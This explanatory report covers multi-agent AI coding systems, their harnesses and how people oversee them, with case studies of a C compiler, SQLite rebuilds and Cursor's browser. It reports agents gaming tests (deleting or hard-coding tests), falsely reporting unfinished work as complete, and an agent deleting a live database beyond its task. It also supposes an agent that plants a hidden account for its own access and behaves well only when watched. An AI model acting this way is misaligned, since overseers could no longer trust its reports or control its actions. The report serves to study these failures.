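# AI agents that build, check and maintain software under high-level human direction

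## What layered software agents are and why they are hard to oversee

A coding agent is a large language model that runs in a loop with tools that let it read files, run commands and act on the results. Programmers first used these agents one at a time and watched them work. Addy Osmani (2026), in *The Factory Model*, distinguishes three generations of tools: autocomplete that predicted the next line, agents that a programmer corrected turn by turn, and autonomous agents that work from a written description for hours, sometimes days. A layered system combines many autonomous agents. Some divide up the work, some write code, some look for faults in it, and some change the other agents' instructions and tests. People set the goal and decide what counts as meeting it.

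The model alone only produces text. Engineers call everything around it the harness. De Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, names four parts that every harness needs: the loop, tools, a way to manage what the model has in view, and controls that hold whether or not the model obeys its instructions, such as a spending limit or an automatic check of the result. Without the controls, the agent still works, but nobody can tell whether it did what it reports. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, read the source code of eleven coding agents and found a harness in every one, from a research program of about 100 lines to commercial products of a million. A project's tests, standing instructions and permissions are also part of the harness, since they shape what an agent does and when it stops.

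A model's context window is the limited amount of text it can take into account at once, including files, command output and its own earlier steps. A long job overfills the window, and the harness then has to summarize or drop material. Osmani warns that on a large project, an agent may miss a rule that sits outside the window. Giving each agent a narrow job is one way around this limit, and one reason to use layers of agents.

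### The life of one change

*Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (Wang and Liu, 2026) uses an order system as its running example. Each order is either "active" or "cancelled", and "cancelled" can mean either that the customer called the order off or that the system closed it because the payment timed out. The owners now want a third status, "expired", for the timeouts. Suppose a person gives that request to a layered system in one sentence.

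The goal goes first to a planner, an agent that splits it into tasks and delegates them. The planner looks through the repository, which holds the project's code and the history of its changes. It then writes a specification, which states what the software must do but not how, and divides the work into three parts: the order and payment code, the software kit that customers' programs use to talk to the shop, and the sales reports.

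A worker is an agent that carries out one task. Each worker edits its own copy of the repository and saves the edits as commits, recorded steps that anyone can later inspect or undo. If two workers change the same lines in different ways, the version-control program cannot combine the edits and reports a merge conflict, which an agent or a person must settle. Wang and Liu describe a harder case, in which the program reports no conflict. The worker on the payment code and the worker on the customer kit use different definitions of "expired", so the combined system is wrong even though each piece is correct by its own definition.

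The payment worker now opens a pull request, a proposal to add its commits to the main version. This starts continuous integration (CI), a service that builds the software and runs the tests on every proposal. Suppose a refund test that passed yesterday now fails. The worker has caused a regression, a fault in something that worked before, so it fixes the fault and tries again. Next, a reviewer agent checks the proposal for faults, as it does only with work it did not write. It objects that if a payment confirmation arrives a minute after the timeout, the shop will keep the customer's money even though the order is marked "expired". The worker revises the code, CI passes, and the system merges the change into the main version.

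*Software Factories, Light and Dark* (Osmani, 2026) presents this route as a closed loop, in which monitoring of the running software adds work to the same queue as people's requests. When an old copy of the customer kit crashes a week later on a status it doesn't recognize, the error report becomes a task, another agent writes a fix, and the fix goes through CI and review. The person who wrote the original request may never learn that handling late payments required a decision.

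Earlier systems, including MetaGPT and ChatDev (both 2023), gave agents company roles such as product manager, architect and engineer. In the tests of *E2Edev* (2025), ChatDev missed requirements because its coding agent got only general guidance from an "executive officer" agent and never saw the detailed list. Barbaste and colleagues examined eleven newer systems. Nine can run several agents, and all eleven use purpose-built loops instead of a general agent framework.

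### Three things called "meta"

A meta-agent is an agent that produces other agents' tasks, instructions or code. The risks depend on which of these it produces.

In the simplest sense, one agent assigns work to others. *Meta-Agent* (2026) describes a system in which one agent divides a job among a graph of worker agents, specifies each worker's required inputs and outputs and how to verify its work, and keeps checking while the workers run. The planner in the order example does a simpler version of this.

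An agent can also change the harness that other agents run in, by adding a test, rewording the standing instructions or widening a permission. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a separate activity, and lists improving a harness without making something else worse as an open problem. The gains can be large. Barbaste and colleagues describe a system that began with only a command line and evolved its own tools, middleware and memory, reaching 71.9 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports. Changes to the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, did not produce the improvement alone.

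Some agents write or rewrite the program that runs a model. With the tool in *Confucius Code Agent* (2025), a developer describes the agent they want, such as one that sorts through failed CI runs. A meta-agent then writes the new agent's configuration and prompts, attaches tools, and tests and patches it until it reaches a target. In *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (2026), which used models from the first half of 2026, only 5 of 39 configurations built agents that beat the human-made baseline. Some agents go further and edit their own code.

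The line between changing a harness and rewriting an agent is blurry because an agent is a model plus a harness. The system that evolved its own tools could count as either. It helps to compare changes by how much work a bad edit affects. A badly defined task spoils one piece of work, while a weakened test lets faults through in every later change. An agent that can rewrite other agents may also be able to rewrite the one that checks the work.

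### Shapiro's five levels

How much people still do varies from team to team. The entrepreneur Dan Shapiro proposed a scale for this in *The Five Levels*, a post based on watching "dozens of companies struggling to put AI to work writing code". The scale is modelled on the US government's levels of driving automation and, like them, starts at zero, so there are six levels. The table follows Simon Willison's (2026) summary, a short note also titled *The Five Levels*, with some detail from *The Five Levels Are Gated by Verification, Not Intelligence*.

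| Level | Shapiro's name | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Spicy autocomplete | Accepts suggestions or pastes in snippets, approving every character |
| 1 | The coding intern | Hands over small, unimportant pieces and reviews all of them |
| 2 | The junior developer | Programs side by side with the model and still reads every line |
| 3 | The developer | Writes little code and reviews the model's full time |
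| 4 | The engineering team | Works on specifications and plans, then checks whether the tests pass |
| 5 | The dark software factory | Supplies specifications and reads no code |

The name for level 5 comes from robot factories that run with the lights off. Shapiro calls this level "a black box that turns specs into software" and knew of only a handful of people working that way, in teams of fewer than five. Willison had visited one of these teams, at the company StrongDM, where nobody reads the code the agents write.

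The big step for oversight is from level 3 to level 4, where a person stops reading code and starts reading plans and test results. *The Five Levels Are Gated by Verification, Not Intelligence* argues that moving up a level depends on verification, so a new model does not automatically move everyone up. Osmani similarly recommends giving a loop only as much autonomy as you can easily and reliably verify. If that is right, one team can work at different levels on the same day. Osmani would let an agent fix one kind of untidy code every night unattended, but would keep a person involved in anything that touches logins or billing.

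### A short goal leaves decisions open

Wang and Liu list some of the questions that the one-sentence request for an "expired" status leaves open. Besides the late payment, someone must decide how to handle refunds already in progress and old records that may not show which kind of "cancelled" they were. Someone must also decide what an old customer kit should do with a status it doesn't recognize, and which day the sales reports switch over. If the person who made the request doesn't settle these points, an agent will, and in a layered system the planner's guess reaches the workers as an instruction.

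In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested what agents do with such gaps. They took 69 software operations tasks, such as deleting old branches or rolling back a release, and worded each in 32 ways, from fully explicit to phrases like "the old one" that fit several objects, while keeping everything else the same. Across five pairings of agent and model, agents acted on a wrong object or did more than the task needed in 55.8 to 67.8 percent of the runs in which they acted. Most of the wordings were deliberately vague, and the experimenters had switched off requests for confirmation, so these figures are weak evidence of how often such errors happen at work. They do show that agents mostly guess when they could stop or ask. The paper also describes a 2026 incident at PocketOS. An agent was reportedly working on a test copy of the company's system, but its instruction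 had not confined it to that copy, and it deleted the live database and its backups.

How an agent fails depends on which part of its instructions is missing or unclear. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) blurred or removed the goal, the context or the constraints in 48 tasks and ran five models in four harnesses, for 20,160 runs in total. When the goal was unclear, the share of runs that finished the task fell by 57.2 percentage points, a failure that people at least notice. When the constraints were unclear, that share fell by only 2.1 points, but the share of runs that kept within the constraints fell by 73.0 points.

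Every workplace has rules that an agent is never shown. Nobody should blame the agent for breaking them, but a person who checks only whether the job is finished won't notice the violations. Huang and colleagues estimate that answering the questions their agents asked would allow them to complete a lot of unfinished work but leave most of the violations in place, presumably because an agent doesn't ask about a rule it has no hint of. Running more agents makes the problem worse. When dozens work from one vague specification, Osmani writes, the result is "each one going slightly wrong in a slightly different direction".

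### Code and tests can share one misunderstanding

A test needs an input and an expected answer, so its reliability depends on where that answer comes from. An oracle is a trusted source of correct answers, such as an older program that already does the job. When one agent writes both the code and the expected answers, there is no oracle. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) show that the agent derives both the program and its tests from its own reading of the specification. If that reading differs from the specification, the program passes every test even though both the program and the tests are wrong, and this can happen without the agent cheating.

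*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which the model Kimi K3 had to write a program to calculate how a material hardens as it deforms. The model misread one material parameter and used the same misreading in the code and in the expected test results, so its own tests passed, but the program failed four of the five independent checks. Shared errors or unchecked assumptions like this appeared in 71 cases, 28.5 percent of the failed submissions studied.

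The usual remedy is a held-out test, one that the agents writing the code cannot see or change. Held-out tests also show how reliable an agent's own tests are. In *FeatureArc* (2026), agents added features to a project in stages, and of the stages that ended with the agent's own tests passing, only 52.7 percent passed the hidden ones. Where the same stage of a task had sometimes ended with the agent's own tests passing and sometimes with them failing, the code passed the hidden tests 52.9 percent of the time after a pass and 47.9 percent after a failure, so the agent's own tests barely predicted the hidden result.

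Agents then build later work on the errors that get through. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten agents chains of 20 requests from the histories of real Python projects, with each request starting from whatever code the last one had left. The agents completed 95 percent of the requests taken one at a time, but only 51 percent of the chains. A request was about twice as likely to fail if it started from broken code. Once somebody had verified the agents' code, it was nearly as good a base for further work as human code, so the problem was the mistakes nobody had caught.

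In the same study, agents that reviewed finished code for such errors judged it correctly 53 percent of the time. Some accepted 77 to 95 percent of the wrong implementations, while stricter agents rejected about half of the correct ones. At those rates, the reviewer in the order example could easily have missed the late payment. It helped more to tell agents only that an outside check had failed and give them one chance to repair the code, which raised the share of completed chains from 51 to 59 percent.

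Sion and April's own experiment had more encouraging results for agents as checkers. They planted 46 faults in three small services, and a verifier agent with a fresh context caught more of them than the builder's tests did. Using a different company's model as the verifier brought no further improvement. The builders' original programs were correct, so the experiment measures how thorough the tests were and does not show whether a fresh verifier would correct a builder's misreading of the specification. The two results are easier to reconcile given that the reviewers that did badly were judging finished code, whereas Sion and April's verifier began by writing tests from the specification, before it had seen the code.

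### Agents produce more than people can read

Suppose twenty workers each open five pull requests a day, with 200 changed lines in each. A reviewer who spent ten seconds on each of those 20,000 lines would need more than 55 hours to review one day's output, and ten seconds is too short to notice that a payment might arrive late.

Osmani uses the term "comprehension debt" for the gap between how much code exists and how much of it any person still understands. Osmani reports that Dex Horthy, co-founder of HumanLayer, ran an automated software factory for about four months without anyone looking at the code. It ended in a major failure that took painstaking manual debugging to locate. This is a secondhand account of one practitioner's experience, but Horthy builds such systems, so the story goes against his own interest.

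Requiring human approval does not ensure effective oversight. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that users of its agent Claude Code approve 93 percent of the permission requests they see. Perhaps most of those requests deserve approval, but Anthropic took the figure as a sign of user fatigue and built a mode with fewer requests.

The more promising answer is to give people something shorter to read. Osmani suggests having them review a two-hundred-line plan before the work starts, which is better than searching two thousand lines of code for decisions afterwards. Sion and April propose a "verification contract", a list of what the builders must demonstrate before release. A person approves the list in advance, and it grows with the number of requirements rather than the amount of code. The weakness of both ideas is that a shorter document leaves more out, and an agent will decide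 whatever is missing.

### Honest mistakes, reward hacking and wrong goals

Quite different kinds of agent behavior can lead to software that passes its checks but is still wrong. In the earlier example of the "expired" status, a worker might start the payment clock when the customer opens the basket, even though the owners meant it to start when the customer places the order, and write tests that make the same assumption. This would be an honest mistake, because the agent was trying to do the job but misunderstood it.

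Reward hacking means satisfying a measure of success without doing what it was meant to capture. Here the worker might write code that returns "expired" for exactly the order numbers in the test file, or delete the test that keeps failing. Sion and April explain that this is always a danger because the loop ends as soon as the visible tests pass, and far more programs pass those tests than meet the specification. They define the evaluation gap as the probability that a program passes the visible tests minus the probability that it passes hidden tests of the same specification. They also cite experiments in which the tests contradict the specification, so that any pass must come from a shortcut. Agents in those experiments deleted tests, and some redefined basic operators in the programming language. A misread specification can also produce an evaluation gap, so someone has to look at how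 the code passes the tests to tell hacking from honest error.

An agent could also deliberately pursue a goal that conflicts with what people want, and act on it from one task to the next. It might implement the "expired" status flawlessly and, in the same pull request, add a hidden account that preserves its own access to the system. Every test would pass, including the held-out ones, because nobody would have thought to test for such an account. The experiments described above could not have detected this kind of agent because they score results, which do not reveal the agent's aim. Independent tests and a clear error message help a lot against honest mistakes, and keeping test files out of the workers' reach makes hacking harder, but these measures do little about an agent that behaves well wherever it expects a check. People would have to rely on tight permissions and on records of what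 the agent did when it had no reason to think anyone was looking.

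## Sixteen agents write a C compiler without a manager

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher on Anthropic's Safeguards team, had sixteen agents write a compiler for the programming language C, with no planner to divide the work. A compiler translates source code into assembly, a readable form of a processor's instructions. An assembler turns the assembly into machine code, and a linker joins the pieces into one program. The new compiler had to build the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. The kernel's code relies on many peculiarities of GCC, a free compiler.

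*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, 2026) describes giving the same job to earlier Claude models. Opus 4.5 was the first to produce a compiler that passed large test suites, but that compiler couldn't compile any large real project. The February 2026 experiment used the next model, Opus 4.6. Carlini asked for an optimizing compiler that worked like GCC and could target several kinds of processor, specified a few parts of the design, and left the rest to the agents.

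### A loop, a container and a folder of locks

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, normally stops when it finishes a piece of work or has a question. Carlini ran it in an endless loop, using a script of a few lines that starts a new session with the same instructions whenever the last one finishes. He instructed the agent to break the problem into small pieces, track them, choose what to do next and carry on until the result was perfect. Every session begins with an empty context, so the agents had to keep notes on the state of the project for later sessions.

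Each agent worked in its own container, a sealed-off environment with its own copy of the repository and no internet access. The script switched off Claude Code's permission requests, so the container was the main protection for the host machine. One agent accidentally ended its own loop by running a command that killed every running shell.

Carlini used text files as locks to keep two agents from working on the same task. To claim the work on "if" statements, for example, an agent adds a file named after that task to a shared folder called "current_tasks". If another agent tries to claim the same task, the version-control program rejects the claim, and that agent has to pick a different task. When the first agent finishes, it merges in the other agents' changes, uploads its own and deletes the lock.

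The agents did not communicate in any other way and had no orchestrator, though other teams, such as Cursor's, have put planner agents above their workers. An agent usually took what Carlini calls the "next most obvious" problem, but he gave some agents standing roles. One merged duplicate code, another criticized the design as an experienced Rust programmer would, and others worked on documentation or speed.

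### The Linux kernel stops parallel work

This arrangement works well with a test suite because each agent can take a different failing test. Once the compiler passed 99 percent of the tests, each agent worked on getting a different small open-source project to compile. Compiling the kernel, however, is one giant task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so sixteen agents were no better than one.

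Carlini got around this by using GCC as an oracle. GCC was known to compile the kernel correctly, and a linker can join files compiled by different compilers. A new test program compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the kernel worked, the new compiler had compiled its files correctly. If it failed, the agent could compile some of those files with GCC instead and try again.

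Suppose the kernel had eight files, and the new compiler mishandled files 2 and 6. Compiling all eight with it would produce a kernel that fails, but the failure wouldn't show which files were responsible. Instead, one agent compiles files 3 and 6 with the new compiler and the other six with GCC. The kernel fails, and it still fails when file 3 is also compiled with GCC, so the new compiler must be mishandling file 6. Another agent does the same with files 2 and 7. Its kernel also fails, but works when file 2 is compiled with GCC, so the new compiler must be mishandling file 2. The two agents now have different bugs to fix and can work at the same time.

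After both repairs, every file works when the new compiler handles it alone, yet the build of all eight still fails. Suppose file 4 passes a small number to file 7 in a slot with room for a larger one. When the new compiler translates file 4, it leaves old digits in the unused half of the slot, and when it translates file 7, it reads the whole slot. GCC clears the unused half when writing and ignores it when reading, so the fault disappears whenever GCC compiles either file. To find such pairs, Carlini used delta debugging, which narrows down a failure through repeated trials. In the toy kernel, it could go like this:

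| Files given to the new compiler | Kernel | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | Fails | A fault remains |
| 1 to 4 | Works | These four are fine together |
| 5 to 8 | Works | The fault needs a file from each half |
| 1 to 4, with 5 and 6 | Works | The second file is 7 or 8 |
| 1 to 4, with 7 | Fails | It is 7 |
| 7, with 1 and 2 | Works | The first file is 3 or 4 |
| 7, with 3 | Works | It must be 4 |
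| 7, with 4 | Fails | Files 4 and 7 fail together |

Eight files make only 28 pairs, so an agent could have tried them all. *CCC vs GCC* (harshanu.space, 2026) counts 2,844 C files in a standard Linux 6.9 build, which make about four million pairs.

Mixing compilers also exposes errors that would otherwise cancel out. *TinyMonOS* (Monperrus, 2026) describes another agent-written compiler that used the same wrong formula to write arrays and to read them. Its programs seemed to work until one of them read an array that Linux had written. If GCC had compiled half the files, the error would probably have appeared sooner.

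### What $20,000 bought

In two weeks the agents ran nearly 2,000 sessions at a cost of just under $20,000. They read 2 billion tokens, the word fragments that models process, and wrote 140 million. They produced a compiler of about 100,000 lines of Rust that could build a bootable Linux 6.9 for x86, ARM and RISC-V processors. It could also compile the databases PostgreSQL, SQLite and Redis, the video tool FFmpeg and the game Doom. It passed 99 percent of the tests in most compiler test suites, including GCC's "torture" tests.

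The price covers only the use of the model. Edwards (2026), in *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler*, notes that it excludes Carlini's labor, the training of the model and the decades of work behind GCC and the test suites. Few software projects start with a finished program like GCC that already gives the right answers.

Carlini reported that the compiler still relied on GCC for some steps. An x86 computer starts up in an old 16-bit mode, and Linux allows at most 32 kilobytes of code for that phase. The new compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes, so it calls GCC for this step, which Carlini describes as cheating. The agents had only begun work on an assembler and a linker, which were still buggy, and the demonstration video used GCC's.

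The agents kept working after Carlini's post, and the project's README, Anthropic's *CCC — Claude's C Compiler*, lists a built-in assembler and linker as the default. When harshanu.space tested the compiler three days after the post, it compiled all 2,844 kernel files without an error, but linking failed with some 40,784 undefined references and produced no kernel. The built-in assembler and linker may have been the cause, since the test had not turned on the option to use GCC's assembler and the errors came from the tables a linker uses to connect the files.

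The compiler also produced slow code. Even with all optimizations on, its code was less efficient than GCC's with all optimizations off. In the harshanu.space test, SQLite took 10.3 seconds to run a set of operations when compiled by GCC without optimization, and 2 hours 6 minutes when compiled by the new compiler. The answers were correct. Nearly all of the extra time, 7,432 seconds, came from one query that GCC's version finished in 0.047 seconds. The other operations ran perhaps 10 to 20 times slower than in GCC's version.

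The post attributes the slowdown to inefficient machine code that takes about four times as long per step, made worse by poor use of the processor's cache. That can't be the whole explanation, because a program that is a few times slower at each step is only a few times slower overall, however many steps it takes. More likely, the compiled SQLite took far more steps than it should have, perhaps because the compiler mistranslated the code that chooses how to search. A test that compares only answers would miss such a fault.

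Carlini added continuous integration and stricter rules to stop agents from merging changes that broke working code only near the end of the project, when new features kept breaking old ones. Carlini "tried (hard!)" to remove several of the limitations but "wasn't fully successful", and bug fixes often caused regressions. Edwards took this as a sign that the models of the time had a practical ceiling of around 100,000 lines.

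### Lattner reads the code

Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM, read the agents' source code and its history. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026) calls the compiler "a competent textbook implementation", of the kind a strong undergraduate team might produce early in a project. He was impressed that the agents had kept one architecture coherent across so many parts, but saw nothing new in it.

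Carlini's account mostly covers what the compiler can do, while Lattner criticized its design. Several design choices looked to him like ways to pass tests, where a human engineer would have chosen something more general. He called the code generator a "toy" and objected that the optimizer rereads finished assembly text instead of working on the compiler's internal representation. The compiler also appeared to have the parts of the operating system's header files that its tests needed hard-coded, instead of reading the files, which declare standard functions. Lattner considered this the most serious problem and expected the compiler to do badly outside its tests.

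Some early evidence supported this. Within hours of the release, a user reported that the README's example, a program that prints a one-line greeting, failed on newly installed Fedora and Ubuntu systems because the compiler couldn't find two standard headers. Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026), a compiler writer's inspection, found the code well organized but noted that it accepted many invalid programs, including ones that did arithmetic on whole records. The post attributes this to training data made up of code that compiles. Carlini's tests may have contributed too, since making the compiler reject invalid code doesn't help an agent get SQLite to compile.

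Regehr (2026) provides the best evidence on whether the compiler works outside its tests. Regehr's research group makes tools that write random C programs to catch compilers producing wrong code. In an early trial, the compiler mistranslated 14 of 101 programs from one tool and 5 of 101 from another. Regehr cut failing programs down to a few lines each and had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, repair the compiler. After 11 fixes, about 200,000 new programs from each tool exposed no further mistranslations. Regehr had thought it quite possible that the design was too specialized to be repaired, so the result is evidence against the most pessimistic reading of Lattner's review. But the tools cover only part of C, and they don't check the compiler's speed or whether it rejects invalid code.

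*Physics Is All You Need* (2026), which adapts Carlini's method to scientific software, argues that checking against an oracle is enough for a compiler because GCC's output fully captures what "correct" means. Regehr's 11 bugs show that an oracle is not enough, since GCC could have exposed every one of them during the experiment, but only if the tests had included programs that triggered them.

Carlini's description of the work as "clean-room" is also in dispute. He means that the agents had no internet access, but the phrase usually means that the builders have never seen the original, and Lattner is confident that the model learned from both GCC and LLVM. Lattner, who also learned from GCC, sees nothing wrong with that. But it means we can learn less from the experiment about software with no well-known predecessor.

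### A person kept changing the tests

Carlini describes the agents as working "without active human intervention", which seems to be true of the code itself. According to the README's only human-written paragraph, nobody programmed alongside the agents or commented on the quality of their code. The same paragraph advises against using the compiler and adds, "None of it has been validated for correctness."

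Most of Carlini's effort went into the harness. Carlini found test suites, wrote build scripts for open-source projects, watched for mistakes and designed new tests to catch them. Long test output was filling up the agents' context, so the harness began to print a few lines and save the rest to a file. Agents would also spend hours running tests, so Carlini added an option to run a random 1 or 10 percent of them. Each agent kept the same sample so it could recognize a regression, but the samples differed between agents so that together they still covered all the tests.

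One user quoted in InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* objected that an engineer had to "constantly redesign tests" and find a way out when all sixteen agents got stuck. That description is fair, because although the agents decided what to work on next, Carlini noticed when they all stalled on the kernel or kept breaking old features, and he changed the harness. He was doing some of a manager's job, which is partly why the project had no manager agent.

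Later experiments suggest that the person's share of the work can vary a lot. In Monperrus's project, one agent running Claude Sonnet 5 wrote a small operating system and its own assembler, compiler and linker. Monperrus set the goals and answered a few questions, and the agent built its own tests. The compiler handles only a reduced form of C, so the job was much smaller than Carlini's. Of the 113 defects found in the system, 45 produced no error message. Another 12 were in the tests and the tools around them, and the worst of those reported success after a failure.

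Gregory Kurtzer, a founder of the CentOS version of Linux, was more closely involved in his project. Kurtzer explains in *Ginux* that a person set the architecture, milestones and acceptance criteria, and one long-running agent built a Linux-compatible kernel in eleven days. The kernel has about 139,000 lines and cost about $8,000, according to Huxiu's *CentOS创始人用Codex在11天内编写13.9万行Rust内核Ginux* (2026). It exceeds the size limit Edwards suggested, though it was built with a newer model and much more human direction.

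### Kyars counts the cost of coordination

A few days after Carlini's post, Kian Kyars tried a similar arrangement on a small budget. *Building SQLite with a small swarm* (Kyars, 2026) describes how six agents, two each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, wrote a database engine modelled on SQLite. One Claude session first wrote the design notes, a code outline and a test script. The six agents then ran in endless loops, claimed tasks with lock files and checked their results against the real SQLite.

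In three days they produced about 19,000 lines of Rust, which passed all 282 tests they had written. On an outside test suite, the engine passed only 64 queries. In a file of more than 1,000 queries, most failures came from parts of the query language that the engine didn't support.

Of the project's 154 commits, 84 (54.5 percent) only claimed tasks, released them or cleared stale locks, which remain when an agent stops without deleting its lock file. These commits were surely a much smaller share of the work, since creating a lock takes moments and writing a feature can take hours. Kyars suspects that usage limits cut off many sessions, which would have left extra locks to clear. Carlini published no comparable count, so we can't tell whether the sixteen agents used a larger share of their commits to manage locks.

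Kyars considered duplicated code a bigger problem than the locks. A lock keeps two agents from taking the same task, but it can't stop them from writing the same helper function for two different tasks. Carlini assigned an agent to merge such duplicates. Kyars planned one too, but it ran only once, at the end of the project, and stopped halfway through.

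## Cursor's planner and worker agents, from a web browser to SQLite

Cursor sells a code editor with built-in AI agents. In January 2026 it announced that hundreds of agents had written a web browser, and in July a redesigned version of the system rebuilt the database program SQLite. Wilson Lin, the engineer behind the work, started with agents of equal rank, like Carlini's, and ended up with a hierarchy in which some agents plan and others write code. For SQLite, Cursor ran the old and new harnesses with the same models, so the results show how much the harness can matter.

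### Agents of equal rank avoid hard problems

The browser began as Lin's personal project. *Towards self-driving codebases* describes how Lin asked a single agent to plan a browser, then repeatedly told it to keep going. The agent wrote good code in small pieces, but it lost track of the project and often said it had succeeded when it was far from finished.

Lin then had several agents coordinate through one shared file that listed what each was doing. An agent had to lock the file before changing it. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that agents held the lock too long, forgot to release it, or changed the file without locking it. Twenty agents got about as much done as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting. Carlini's sixteen agents avoided this delay, probably because each lock covered only one task.

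Cursor replaced the lock with optimistic concurrency control. Agents could read the file at any time, but an agent's change would fail if another agent had altered the file since it last read it. For example, if two agents see that nobody is working on fonts, the first to claim the task gets it. The second agent's claim fails because the file has changed, so it reads the file again and picks another task. Agents don't have to wait for a lock, and one that crashes can't block the others.

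This was more robust, but the agents still chose small, safe changes. No agent took responsibility for a hard problem or for making a whole feature work, and the agents could work for a long time without making progress.

### Planners delegate and workers work alone

Next, Cursor gave the agents different roles. A planner wrote the plan, an executor led the work and gave tasks to workers, and a judge decided whether to run another round. But each round took as long as its slowest worker, and nobody could change the plan mid-round when a worker found a problem.

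Cursor then merged the planner and the executor into one agent that ran continuously. It had to plan, research, assign tasks, review and merge code, and decide when the job was finished. It began to pause at random, do the workers' jobs itself and declare unfinished work complete. Lin concluded that the agent had too many roles.

In the final design, a root planner is responsible for the whole goal and writes no code. It creates subplanners for parts of the goal that are large enough, and they can create subplanners of their own. For a browser, the root planner might give page styling to one subplanner, which gives grid layouts to another, which asks a worker to calculate column widths. Each worker has its own copy of the repository and doesn't communicate with other workers. When it finishes, it sends the planner that requested the work a single report covering what it did, any concerns,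 and where it departed from the task. The planner can then issue new tasks.

In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin attributes the success of this design to how it handles the limits of the context window. A single agent on a long job has to keep track of both the overall goal and the current detail, and it tends to lose one of them. Dividing the roles keeps the planner's context from filling up with code and lets each worker use all of its context for one narrow task. Lin suspects this matters more than having many agents work at once.

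Cursor had also used an integrator, an agent that checked and merged the other agents' work, but removed it because hundreds of workers had to wait for it.

### The browser run and the errors Cursor accepted

The longest run lasted about a week and produced more than a million lines of code, peaking at roughly 1,000 commits an hour. Willison (2026) reports in *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, an interview write-up, that about 2,000 agents were running at the busiest time, around 300 on each machine. The agents could check their work against the Rust compiler, copies of the web standards and, in the earlier stages, reference images of how pages should look.

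Once a run had started, people could only stop it, so they influenced the browser by changing the instructions between runs. The architecture of an early version couldn't grow into a full browser, which Lin blames on the initial specification. Agents also paid too little attention to speed until Cursor explicitly asked for it and enforced time limits. The agents made other decisions themselves. One agent switched off JavaScript, the language of interactive web pages, because its engine was still unfinished.

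Cursor at first required every commit to be free of errors, but a single typo could halt the whole system. Many agents would leave their own tasks to fix the same mistake and overwrite each other's repairs. Cursor then let workers commit code with small errors and relied on other agents to fix them soon afterwards. Lin says the error rate stayed low and steady, and suggests having an agent regularly prepare a clean "green" copy for release.

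Even when errors arise at a steady rate and don't accumulate, the software may almost never build. Suppose errors appear at random, one per minute on average, and each takes five minutes to fix. The code then contains five errors on average, and the chance that a copy downloaded at any given moment has none is less than 1 percent.

### Outsiders try the browser

*Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) describes a developer's attempt to build the public copy two days after the announcement. The compiler stopped with 34 errors. CI was also failing, and the developer found no commit among the last 100 that compiled cleanly. At the peak rate, 100 commits represent only six minutes of work, so this fits Lin's account of small errors that come and go. But the announcement had not warned readers that the code might not build.

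Wilson Lin replied on the forum Hacker News that the harness sometimes leaves the repository in an incomplete state, and he merged a newer version that fixed the build. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Willison, 2026), a note that shares its title with Lin's post, describes building and running this version. The browser displayed Google's home page and Willison's own site legibly, with some obvious faults, such as a huge plus sign near Google's search button. Cursor did not present the browser as a finished product. *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) quotes the Cursor engineer Jonas Nelle as saying he "wouldn't download it and delete Chrome today".

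Critics also disputed Cursor's claim that the agents had built the browser "from scratch". The agents used parts of Servo, an existing browser engine, to read page code and match styles, and an existing library for two kinds of page layout. Lin agreed that the agents should have written some of these parts themselves, and explained that the instructions did not specify which libraries they could use. Still, the agents wrote much of the engine, including most of the layout code and the systems that draw text and images.

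Gregory Terzian, a Servo contributor who posts as polyglotfacto, found a more serious problem in the code. The browser treated redrawing the screen as separate from its ordinary tasks, but the web standard makes it one of those tasks, which affects when a page's scripts have to run. A compiler can't detect this kind of mistake, and a screenshot of a simple page won't show it. Terzian argued that a judge agent is no substitute for a human expert who is responsible for the code, and that this approach would never produce a working browser.

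Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor's AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) rates the code's maintainability at 1.3 out of 5, among the worst 5 percent of the systems the firm sees. The firm estimates that a change would take about four times as long as in a well-rated system. It sells the tool behind these ratings, so it has an interest in finding code that needs attention, but its assessment agrees with Terzian's. The firm also cites an estimate that the project used 10 to 20 trillion tokens, which would have cost several million dollars at list prices.

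Within two weeks of Cursor's announcement, embedding-shapes had built a basic browser with a single agent. According to Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, this took three days and 20,000 lines of Rust, with no outside Rust libraries. The result suggests that displaying ordinary pages takes only a small fraction of the code that Cursor's agents wrote. It doesn't show that one agent is as good as 2,000, because the project had a smaller scope and a skilled engineer directed the agent.

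### Two harnesses rebuild SQLite

Cursor chose SQLite for the second experiment because the old system had struggled with it. The agents received the 835-page manual and had to implement all of it in Rust, without SQLite's source code, its tests, the finished program or internet access. Cursor graded the results on sqllogictest, a suite of millions of database queries with known answers. The agents didn't know the suite existed. After each run, people also read the code to check that the agents hadn't cheated or built only the parts the tests cover.

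After four hours, the new harness scored between 73 and 85 percent, depending on the models, and the old one between 11 and 77 percent. The new harness did better with every combination of models and eventually reached 100 percent with all of them. The table lists Lin's other figures alongside the cost of each combination, which comes from The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*.

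| Planner and workers | Old harness | New harness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in both roles | No more than 77% after four hours | 100% in the end | $10,565 |
| Grok 4.5 in both roles | Paused before two hours; over 70,000 merge conflicts; 54 packages | 80% after four hours, 100% in the end; under 1,000 conflicts; 9 packages | $1,928 |
| Opus 4.8 plans, Composer 2.5 works | 97% with 19,013 lines | 100% with 4,645 lines | $1,339 |
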